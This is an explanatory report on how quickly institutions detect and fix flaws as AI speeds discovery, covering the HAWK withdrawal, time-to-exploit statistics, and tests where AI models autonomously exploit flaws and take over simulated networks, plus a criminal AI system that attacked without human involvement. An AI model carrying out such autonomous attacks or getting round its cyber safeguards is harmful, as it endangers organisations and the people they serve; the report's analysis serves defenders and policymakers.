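# Institutional response latency and the safe deployment of capable AI

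## What is institutional response latency, and how is it measured?

Institutional response latency is the time an organisation takes to notice a failure, decide what to do and put the remedy in place. The organisation might be a software supplier with a flawed product, a hospital that runs the product, a standards body, a regulator, or an AI developer whose own system has misbehaved. Security researchers have studied parts of this delay for years, mostly for software flaws. The delay matters more now because AI systems can find in days some flaws that human experts had missed for years, while people still have to check, test and approve the repairs.

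The withdrawal of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, shows how fast a response can be when there are few obstacles. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method for proving that a message or a website is authentic. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published.

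Withdrawing HAWK was easy because nobody had deployed it, so there were no customers to warn or products to update. Larger keys would have restored the intended security, but Leo Ducas, one of the designers, explained in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure HAWK would be too inefficient to compete.

"The next day" also understates how long the response may have taken. *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) puts the gap between the public post and the withdrawal at about 17 hours, but notes that Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June. Measured from that private warning, the response took at least four weeks. It could be longer still if the response counts as complete only when NIST amends its list, which still included HAWK as a candidate on 29 July (The Hacker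 News, 2026).

Cryptography that is already in use takes much longer to replace. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Three days later, Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that the warning referred to weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have brought the migration of their own systems forward by years, but it will still run into the first half of 2027. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that on 15 March 2027, 103 days after the warning, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one type of key that certificate authorities use (Google did not mention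 the discoveries), and that the infrastructure company Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. These are hurried schedules at organisations with strong engineering staff. Outsiders cannot calculate the full latency because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the dates of discovery.

### The life cycle of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is usually present from the time the code is written and can go unnoticed for years. Researchers track its life cycle from discovery, which may be by a researcher, the supplier's own staff, an attacker or an AI system. A well-meaning finder then reports it privately to the supplier, and the two agree on a disclosure window, during which the finder keeps the flaw secret so that the supplier can fix it. The supplier acknowledges the report, writes a patch (a corrected piece of the software) and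 releases it.

Public disclosure often comes at about the same time. The flaw receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and from then on defenders and attackers can read the same description. Someone may also produce an exploit, working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. An exploit's publication is separate from the first real attack, since a researcher can publish a demonstration that no criminal ever uses. Once there is evidence of real attacks, the flaw counts as a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the firm VulnCheck keep separate lists of these. The last event is installation, which happens at a different time in every organisation and leaves no public record.

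*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that a fix preceded public disclosure in about 86% of cases. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 82% for flaws in Java software libraries. In the remaining cases, the flaw was described publicly first, and users waited from a few days to more than four months for a fix. A vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available is called a zero-day.

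### Which two events start and stop the clock

Two intervals are common in the literature. Time-to-exploit runs from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. Remediation time runs from a stated starting event to the installation of the fix on the affected systems. Stating the starting event matters because different events can give very different times. In a hypothetical case, a finder reports a flaw on day −40, the supplier patches and discloses it on day 0, the first exploit appears on day 5 and attackers use it at once, and a company installs the patch on day 43.

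| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's time to patch | Private report | Patch | 40 |
| Time-to-exploit | Disclosure | First attack | 5 |
| Remediation time, from disclosure | Disclosure | Installation | 43 |
| Remediation time, from the report | Private report | Installation | 83 |

All four numbers describe the same flaw, and someone could fairly call any of them "the response time".

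The choice of start and end points also affects who gets blamed for the delay. Hasan and colleagues point out that measuring from disclosure to installation attributes the whole delay to the user, even the days when no fix existed. Among the high-severity flaws in their data whose fix came after disclosure, the median wait for that fix was between 54 and 62 days, depending on the order of the other events. An analyst who looks only at suppliers makes the opposite mistake, because a fix released before disclosure looks well coordinated even if hardly anyone adopts it.

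Their own measure of exposure starts at the report, the release or the disclosure, depending on how the fix came about, and they state the rule. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), written at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, is stricter. It gives each metric exactly one start and one end, because values cannot be compared if the metric's start changes without notice. The stricter rule seems right for comparing organisations, but the public records often lack the dates it requires. Of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, 98% had a disclosure date, only 15.7% had any dated evidence of a patch, and none had a date for the private report. The supplier's time to patch, the first row of the table, therefore cannot be computed from the paper's open data for any of these vulnerabilities.

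The attack dates are also less reliable than they look. About two thirds of those that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks began earlier. More than a thousand fall on days when a catalogue or database added a backlog in bulk, such as 3 November 2021, when CISA opened its list with 287 entries. In their first run, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when someone published an exploit. They caught the error because they had linked every figure to its source record. Most published statistics lack such links.

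Latency figures also depend heavily on whether they are means or medians. The same paper cites work by Householder and colleagues on 3,164 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, where the median time from start to published exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91. A few very late exploits pull the mean up, so a reader who sees only one figure will badly misjudge the other.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

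Response latency in the full sense starts when a failure could first be known and ends when the remedy is in force. It has three parts. Detecting lasts until someone with responsibility learns of the failure. Deciding covers confirming the failure, judging how serious it is, choosing a remedy and getting approval. Acting covers building, testing, distributing and installing the remedy.

With HAWK, detecting took most of the time. Reviewers had examined the scheme for two years, though they were closer to the result than that suggests. The cryptographer Daan van Gent told Leiden University that only a modest step had been missing, and a human researcher reached a similar result later the same week. Deciding took some weeks of private checking, and acting took one message to a mailing list. Deciding took longer than detecting for Anthropic's second result from the same project, an attack on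 a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. For the cryptography now in use, acting takes the longest because so many separate systems have to change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore described the real measure of readiness as agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another, rather than faith in any single one.

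The split is useful because speeding up one part can leave the total almost unchanged. It also helps in judging some of the stronger claims about speed. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene within 27 seconds, the time in which the security firm CrowdStrike recorded an intruder moving onward through a network. That is true of decisions people make during the attack. If they decide beforehand what an automatic control should block, only detecting and acting need to happen in seconds, though an attack that nobody planned for is a harder problem.

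Throughput, the number of problems an organisation can resolve in a given time, is separate from latency but affects it. Suppose a team needs one day per fix and handles one at a time. If one report arrives each day, each is fixed within a day. If two arrive each day, the backlog grows by one daily, and after 30 days a new report joins a queue of 30 and waits about a month, even though each fix still takes only a day of work. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) writes that the backlog grows by the difference between arrivals and repairs, and that it stays under control over the long run only if actionable reports arrive, on average, more slowly than the organisation can fix them.

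A shortage of throughput thus increases latency, including in the earlier stages. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) links overload to longer average times to detect and respond to incidents. But adding throughput does not necessarily shorten the response. If a patch needs two weeks of testing, hiring a second team lets the organisation test twice as many patches, but each one still takes two weeks.

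### The exposure window

What matters most to a defender is how long an attacker could have got in. The exposure window is the period in which an exploit exists and the system still lacks the fix:

**exposure window = max(0, installation date − first-exploit date)**

The "max" sets the result to zero when the fix goes in before the exploit appears. Faghani uses an equivalent form, remediation time minus the time until a reliable exploit is available, and counts both from discovery. Because both times start from the same event, the choice of that event doesn't change the exposure window. The window does depend on the date of the first exploit, which attackers have strong reasons to hide.

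In the invented example, the patch and the disclosure both come on day 0. If an exploit appears on day 5 and the company installs the patch on day 43, the company is exposed for 43 − 5 = 38 days. Installing it on day 3 would have avoided any exposure. If the exploit instead appears on day −7, a week before the patch, installing on day 43 gives 43 − (−7) = 50 days of exposure, and installing on day 3 still gives 10. Even a company that installs the patch on day 0 has been exposed for 7 days. Faster installation cannot shorten those 7 days, but an earlier patch from the supplier, a temporary restriction on the affected system, or taking the system offline could.

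The formula counts every day equally, although some days are more dangerous than others. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. The volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. If that pattern is general, the threat spreads from a few chosen targets to everyone once a flaw is public, so prompt installation keeps much of its value even against a zero-day. The formula also applies to only one system at a time. A company with a thousand machines has a separate window of exposure for each, and an intruder may need only the machine that stays exposed longest.

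### Slow institutions as a limit on AI release

The claim at issue is that slow institutions, as well as model behaviour, limit how safely developers can release capable AI. Discussions of release safety usually centre on behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or pursues goals its developer did not intend. But the same model with the same safeguards would do less damage if organisations repaired flaws within two days than if they took two months. The claim concerns AI-exposed failures, which include both flaws in software, standards or procedures that an AI system finds or makes easy to exploit, and failures of AI systems themselves.

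Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue on economic grounds that many firms have patched slowly with few consequences because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce. AI can do much of that work, so attacks on these "trailing-edge organizations" become worth launching, and exploits arrive sooner. This is an inference from attackers' incentives, and measurements of actual attacks could support or weaken it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, reaches a compatible view, that organisational limits "increasingly shape, rather than merely follow from" security outcomes. The mismatch in speed is larger for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities that improve from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years.

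*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond. It explains that safeguards can hold even when the interval is shorter. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

The claim would also be much weaker if most of the harm came from attacks that begin before a patch exists. Installation speed would then matter little, and the claim would depend on how quickly suppliers and defenders detect flaws. It would be weaker too if the worst failures came from the models' own conduct and no outside institution could repair them.

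## How soon are software flaws attacked after disclosure?

How long a system stays exposed depends on when it is first attacked, and published estimates of that date differ by months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers first used a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck report, gives a median for the same year of 120 days after the flaw's CVE entry appeared. Both figures can be correct because they cover different flaws, count from different events and use different averages. Attacks probably come sooner after disclosure now than in 2018, but the change is much smaller than the most quoted figures suggest, and most of the recorded change came before AI agents could have contributed much.

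### Four series and what they count

Mandiant's time-to-exploit is the average time it takes to exploit a flaw, measured before or after the release of a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It covers only flaws with evidence of real attacks. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives an average of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 for 2020 to early 2021. The average then fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, meaning that, on average, exploitation came before the patch.

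These averages come from small samples of 246 flaws for 2021–22 and 138 for 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), posted on a Google forum, reports that 97 of the 138 were zero-days and 41 were "n-days", which attackers first used after a patch was available.

SoS-VO's summary measures the time to attack from public disclosure instead of from the patch. In an earlier Mandiant analysis published on Google Cloud, the patch came out on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, and about nine days after disclosure on average. If that gap still held, attacks that came an average of seven days before the patch would have come an average of two days after disclosure.

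The Zero Day Clock, a public website by Sergej Epp, head of security at the firm Sysdig, shows the sharpest fall in the time from disclosure to attack. According to its *Methodology*, the site takes flaws that CISA or VulnCheck lists as exploited and groups them by the year in the CVE number. It counts the days from each flaw's appearance in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest exploit date on record. The median was 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for both 2025 and 2026, although the 2026 figure rests on only 44 flaws. The method has changed. An early version accepted the posting of demonstration code as an exploit date, and a later one gave a 2021 median of 84 days, according to Resilient Cyber, compared with 68 in the current version.

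Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers a narrower group of flaws, those with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 that were published in the year in question and later added to CISA's KEV list. The median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. These figures measure the time to CISA's listing, which can come well after the first attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) states that VulnCheck had evidence of attacks before CISA did in most cases, sometimes by years. Rapid7's figures would therefore fall if CISA added entries faster, even if attacks came no sooner.

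VulnCheck's own series counts flaws by when the first evidence of an attack appeared, however old the flaws are. It counted 884 in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026.

| Series | Flaws included | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Disclosed in the period, with evidence of attack | Patch | First known attack | Mean: 63 (2018–19), 5 (2023), −7 (2025, estimated) |
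| Zero Day Clock | On a KEV list, grouped by year of CVE number | Entry in the national database | Earliest exploit date | Median: 771 (2018), 5.3 (2023), 0 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Severity 7–10, published that year, later on CISA's list | Publication | CISA listing | Median: 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
| Garrity | First evidence of attack in the period, any age | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of attack | Median: 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |

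### What a negative average means

Five hypothetical flaws show how much the answer depends on the choice of statistic. Each is disclosed and patched on day 0, and their first attacks come on days −60, −2, 0, 5 and 22.

**mean = (−60 − 2 + 0 + 5 + 22) / 5 = −35 / 5 = −7**

The median, or middle value, is 0, the day of disclosure. The mean of all five flaws is −7, a week before disclosure. For the two flaws attacked only after disclosure, the mean is (5 + 22) / 2 = 13.5 days, or about two weeks after. All three are accurate summaries of the same five flaws. The −60 strongly affects the overall mean. If that attack had begun on day −10, the mean would be +3 and the median would still be 0.

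Prompt patching can still prevent some attacks when the mean is −7. In the example, an organisation that installs every patch on day 3 beats the attackers to two flaws out of five. Users often have time to patch real n-days too. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, relays a Google finding that attackers used 12% of n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which left users more than a month to patch the other 44%.

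Prompt patching also helped with a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint server software, even though the flaw's time-to-exploit was negative. At least two groups attacked it in 2025 before the patches came out, and three more began afterwards, according to Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's review. An organisation that patched at once was safe from those three, provided nobody had already broken in.

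Mandiant's mean also changes with the mix of zero-days and n-days. CPO Magazine reports that zero-days made up 61% to 62% of the flaws in earlier years and 70% in 2023. Suppose that zero-days average −10 days and n-days +100. A 62:38 mix then gives 0.62 × (−10) + 0.38 × 100 = 31.8 days, close to Mandiant's real figure for 2021–22. A 70:30 mix gives 23 days, a drop of almost nine days even though attackers are no faster with either kind of flaw. Faster attacks on patched flaws are a likely cause of the rest of the real drop, to 5 days, since Mandiant saw these attacks speed up as well.

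Zero-days did not become more common after 2023, so the continued fall in the mean needs a different explanation. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and see the numbers stabilising. Attackers may be exploiting patched flaws even sooner, or investigators may be tracing zero-day attacks further back. Victims of attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, received extortion emails in September 2025, and Mandiant then found evidence of successful attacks dating from August. Tracing attacks further back in this way makes the mean more negative even if attackers do nothing differently.

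### Recent flaws have had less time

A more serious problem with the Zero Day Clock is that it includes a flaw only once somebody has recorded an attack on it, and older flaws have had more time for that to happen. At the site's last audit, on 11 May 2026, the data could include a flaw from early 2018 that was first attacked more than eight years later. For a flaw from 2025, the longest possible delay was 495 days, or about 16 months. The median delay for 2018 was 771 days, which no flaw from 2025 could have reached by then, whatever attackers did.

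The same thing happens in the invented example if the analyst stops looking on day 10. The flaw attacked on day 22 is then missing from the data, so the mean drops from −7 to −14.25 and the median from 0 to −1, even though no attack came sooner.

The site's own table shows a sign of this effect. Flaws with an exploit date on or before publication day rose from 48% of the 2024 group to 54% of the 2025 group, but their number fell from about 298 out of 620 to about 261 out of 483. The percentage most likely rose because many of the slower attacks on 2025 flaws had not yet happened or reached the lists.

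Short follow-up can't explain everything, because it removes late attacks and does not add early ones. The 2018 group has only about 52 flaws with an exploit date by publication day, so the number grew fivefold by 2025. Some of that growth is probably real. Some of it is better record-keeping, since almost nobody tracked exploitation in 2018, as Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out. (Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with VulnCheck's, and argues that the Clock's chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else".)

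Catalogues that added backlogs of older flaws in bulk also inflate the delays for those flaws. If a supplier disclosed a flaw on 1 July 2018 and criminals attacked it a week later, but the only attack date on record is 3 November 2021, when CISA's list opened, the flaw's time-to-exploit is recorded as 1,221 days instead of 7. For flaws from before 2022, the Clock fills gaps with dates from a database of exploit code. This avoids some of these errors, but the dates show when code appeared rather than when an attack took place.

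*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) already uses the series to argue that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, commits manufacturers to a race they cannot win. An exponential curve fits the decline in the median with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a good fit shows only that the decline is smooth, and follow-up that is a year shorter for each new group of flaws would also help produce a smooth decline. The site's audit confirmed that the published numbers can be reproduced from the sources, but not that the dates in the sources are right.

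### Who records the attacks, and when

Counts of zero-days differ widely between sources. For 2024, Jericho found 320 on the Zero Day Clock and 89 in VulnDB, and Google counted 78. The Clock treats a flaw as a zero-day if its exploit date is no later than its date in the national database, but the database date can be well after public disclosure. Suppose a supplier announces and patches a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March, and the database entry appears on 10 March. The attack came four days after disclosure, but the Clock records −5 days and counts the flaw as a zero-day. Jericho's most extreme example of a late entry is CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that had been public since 1983. VulnCheck also measures from CVE publication, and warns that not all same-day cases are zero-days.

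Rapid7's trend in the number of exploited flaws has a similar weakness. Rapid7 counted 7 severe flaws published and exploited in 2022, and 146 in 2025. The 2022 figure is implausible as a count of real attacks. The Zero Day Clock's data include 450 exploited flaws with 2022 identifiers, about a third of which have an exploit date on or before the day of publication. For Rapid7's figure to be right, its severity threshold would have to exclude nearly all of them. Much of the twentyfold rise probably comes from growth in Rapid7's own records.

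VulnCheck's method largely avoids the follow-up problem, because an attack on a ten-year-old flaw counts in the year when someone first reports it. But its results depend on who reports attacks. In 2025, 118 sources were first to report an attack on at least one flaw. VulnCheck added CrowdSec, a large new source, and in October it began to include evidence from its own decoys, real vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, the most frequent first reporter was Patchstack, with 70 of the 495 flaws; CISA was first for only 19. Patchstack also assigns CVE numbers to flaws in plugins for WordPress, the website software. Flaws in website-management systems made up a third of the total in that half-year, a larger share than before. If flaws in plugins draw attacks sooner than flaws in other products, this change alone would lower the median.

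### What changed in the first half of 2026

The median in VulnCheck's data fell by a third, from 120 days to 80, but the full distribution in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) does not suggest such a marked acceleration. The top row of the table includes two flaws in each period whose CVE entries were still unpublished.

| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
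| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws attacked by day 31 after disclosure barely changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in the first half of 2026. The median time to attack fell because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old when attacked and a larger share were between a month and a year old. An organisation that took a month to install patches was too late for nearly four in ten of these flaws in both periods.

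Garrity also grouped the flaws by the date of their CVE entry. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The 2026 number may still rise, since evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

Attackers first exploited about 77% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data after publication, but only 30% of those in Mandiant's 2023 sample after the patch. Mandiant investigates targeted intrusions, often by spies and organised extortion groups, whereas VulnCheck's sources also pick up mass attacks on ordinary websites and devices. A ministry or a large bank probably has more reason to worry about zero-days than the average small firm, for which installing patches late is the larger problem. However, both datasets count flaws, so a flaw that attackers use against one victim counts as much as one they use against thousands.

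### How much of the change is due to AI?

Headlines have attributed most of the speedup in exploitation to AI. One example is Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*, about the Zero Day Clock. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) presents Rapid7's timings the same way and omits that they apply only to severe flaws.

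The dates don't fit this explanation well. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. So had 99% of the fall in the Zero Day Clock's median. In Mayoral-Vilches's chronology, an AI agent first exploited real, recently disclosed flaws from their descriptions in an April 2024 experiment. Criminals may have had some help from chatbots in 2023, but the agents that now cause concern did not yet exist.

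Fast exploitation is also older than these series imply. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* examined flaws from three months in late 2017 and found a median of 5.5 days until an exploit was available. Rapid7 (2024) reported that its median time from disclosure to attack had stayed in single-digit days since it began tracking some years earlier. The Zero Day Clock has medians of hundreds of days for some of the same years. The two results are compatible because Rapid7 selects prominent flaws, while the Clock includes many obscure ones whose first recorded attack came years later. Together they suggest that attackers were already quick to exploit the flaws they cared about most.

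Mandiant's investigators do not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Rapid7 attributes the acceleration partly to AI and partly to criminal specialisation, with some groups breaking in and selling the access to others. Time-to-exploit is relevant to only a minority of break-ins. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 24.6% of Rapid7's incidents. In 43.9% of Rapid7's cases, they logged in to valid accounts that lacked a second authentication step.

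In VulnCheck's data, among flaws that attackers had not used by publication day, the share they used within 31 days rose from 12.7% in 2025 (80 of 628) to 19.8% in the first half of 2026 (75 of 379). Such a rise might be expected if AI helps attackers turn published descriptions into working exploits, because the effect should be largest in the first weeks after publication. But growth in reports about website plugins could explain the rise just as well, and none of the four series records whether an attacker used AI. Garrity judges the impact of AI up to June 2026, when the data end, "real but modest" and leaves open what will happen as more capable models become widely available.

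### Most flaws are never attacked

All these intervals exclude flaws with no evidence of an attack, which are the great majority. According to the Zero Day Clock, about 1.5% of all published CVEs have confirmed exploitation. If the five invented flaws represented that 1.5%, about 330 others would have no time-to-exploit. The median therefore describes only the flaws that attackers went on to use, and does not show that a typical flaw is attacked on the day of disclosure. Defenders cannot know on that day which flaws attackers will use.

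Garrity tracks a related ratio, newly exploited flaws divided by newly published CVEs. It fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. At 1.4%, the 495 flaws newly exploited in that half imply about 35,000 new CVEs. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and new CVEs by 45%, so the ratio fell even though attackers exploited more flaws.

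The decline shows that known attacks have not kept pace with the number of newly published flaws. This helps defenders with limited staff, who can concentrate on a few hundred flaws instead of tens of thousands if someone identifies the right ones in time. But the decline doesn't show that a flaw published in 2026 is half as likely to eventually be attacked as one from 2023, because the ratio divides attacks on flaws of all ages by the number of new flaws only. About 30% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were more than a year old when the first evidence of attacks appeared, so many attacks on the 2026 flaws may still be to come.

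Rapid7 reports the opposite trend, with the share of flaws exploited rising from under 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025. It counts only severe flaws exploited in the year they were published, and its 2022 figure rests on a doubtful count of seven cases.

Garrity combined two lists of flaws that AI helped to find, one from researchers at Berkeley and one of flaws credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 flaws, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks. Garrity sees no reason in these data to think AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to attract attackers than others. With only 14 cases, the estimate is imprecise. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be half the general rate of 1.4% or one and a half times it. The two rates are also not directly comparable, because the 1.3% comes from one fixed group of mostly recent flaws, while the 1.4%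 includes attacks on flaws of every age. The comparison also groups flaws by who found them, so if an attacker used AI to exploit a flaw that a human found, that case would count among the ordinary ones.

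## How far has AI shortened the path from flaw to attack?

None of the time-to-exploit series records whether an attacker used AI, so evidence of AI's effect must come from other sources. Controlled tests show what a model can do under known conditions and what it costs, but not whether criminals use models this way. Software that investigators recover from attackers' servers proves that somebody has built an AI attack tool, and sometimes that they used it. Reports on real attacks give victims and dates, but nobody can rerun an attack without AI to see how much longer it would have taken.

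The tests give strong evidence that AI can turn many published flaws into exploits within minutes or hours, often for a few dollars. In real attacks, the clearest change so far is in scale. The best-documented campaign hit 395 organisations in 2026 through flaws in the print-management software PaperCut, but other attackers had used those flaws before a patch existed.

### Controlled tests

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, set a group of cooperating AI agents, which they named CVE-Genie, to reproduce known flaws. For each CVE, the agents had to get the vulnerable version of the software running, produce an exploit, and write a program to check that the exploit worked. They succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Each attempt had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes.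 In earlier trials, successes took about 18 minutes and $2 on average, and failures up to 35 minutes and $4. The $2.77 lies between those two costs, so it probably covers failed attempts too. A working exploit then cost about twice as much:

**841 × $2.77 / 428 ≈ $5.44**

Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw. That is more than 30 times the 18 minutes AI took, but the comparison exaggerates AI's advantage if the older flaws, all memory errors in Linux, were harder to reproduce than the average flaw in the newer sample.

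Reproducing a flaw also falls far short of breaking into a company. Ullah and colleagues' main example is a flaw that only crashes a program. The agents often had a lot of information to work from, since a CVE entry may link to the patch and to a security advisory with demonstration code. When the researchers withheld the advisory for the main example, the agents still succeeded, taking 9 minutes and costing $0.67, though they had been faster and cheaper with it.

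The agents' main difficulty was getting old software to run. In a trial with 60 flaws, they got the software running for 32 and produced valid exploits for 16 of those. An attacker can skip some of the setup because the victim already runs the software. The 2025 models also needed a lot of support. On 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably, OpenAI's o3 model working alone reproduced none.

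Newer models do far better. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. The flaws and conditions differ from those of the 2025 study, so the gap between the two success rates does not measure how much models have improved. In a separate evaluation on recently disclosed flaws, the model also found two zero-days on its own.

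Models still have room to improve on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. On simulated attacks that a model had to carry out from start to finish, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

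The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. That change raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold, and later models have surpassed the projections. Digital Today reports one striking result, rather than an average, from AISI's April tests, in which GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a software-analysis task that might take an expert about 12 hours.

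### The network test

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on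 Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can find its own route through a fairly secure network, but it provides little evidence of whether defenders would have noticed and stopped it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted when it built its harder ranges, responded to the result by advising that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

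Safeguards would slow an attacker who used the public version. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can choose a different model, as the PaperCut operator did.

### Tools on attackers' servers

On 16 November 2026, Google published evidence that criminals had automated the step from patch to exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers a system that its analysts call exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system watches for patches to widely used software, produces an exploit for the flaw each patch fixes, and launches the attack without waiting for a person.

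Attackers had used the system. The server that hosted it also held stolen data, apparently from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. The extent of the damage is unclear because Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had successfully hit (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

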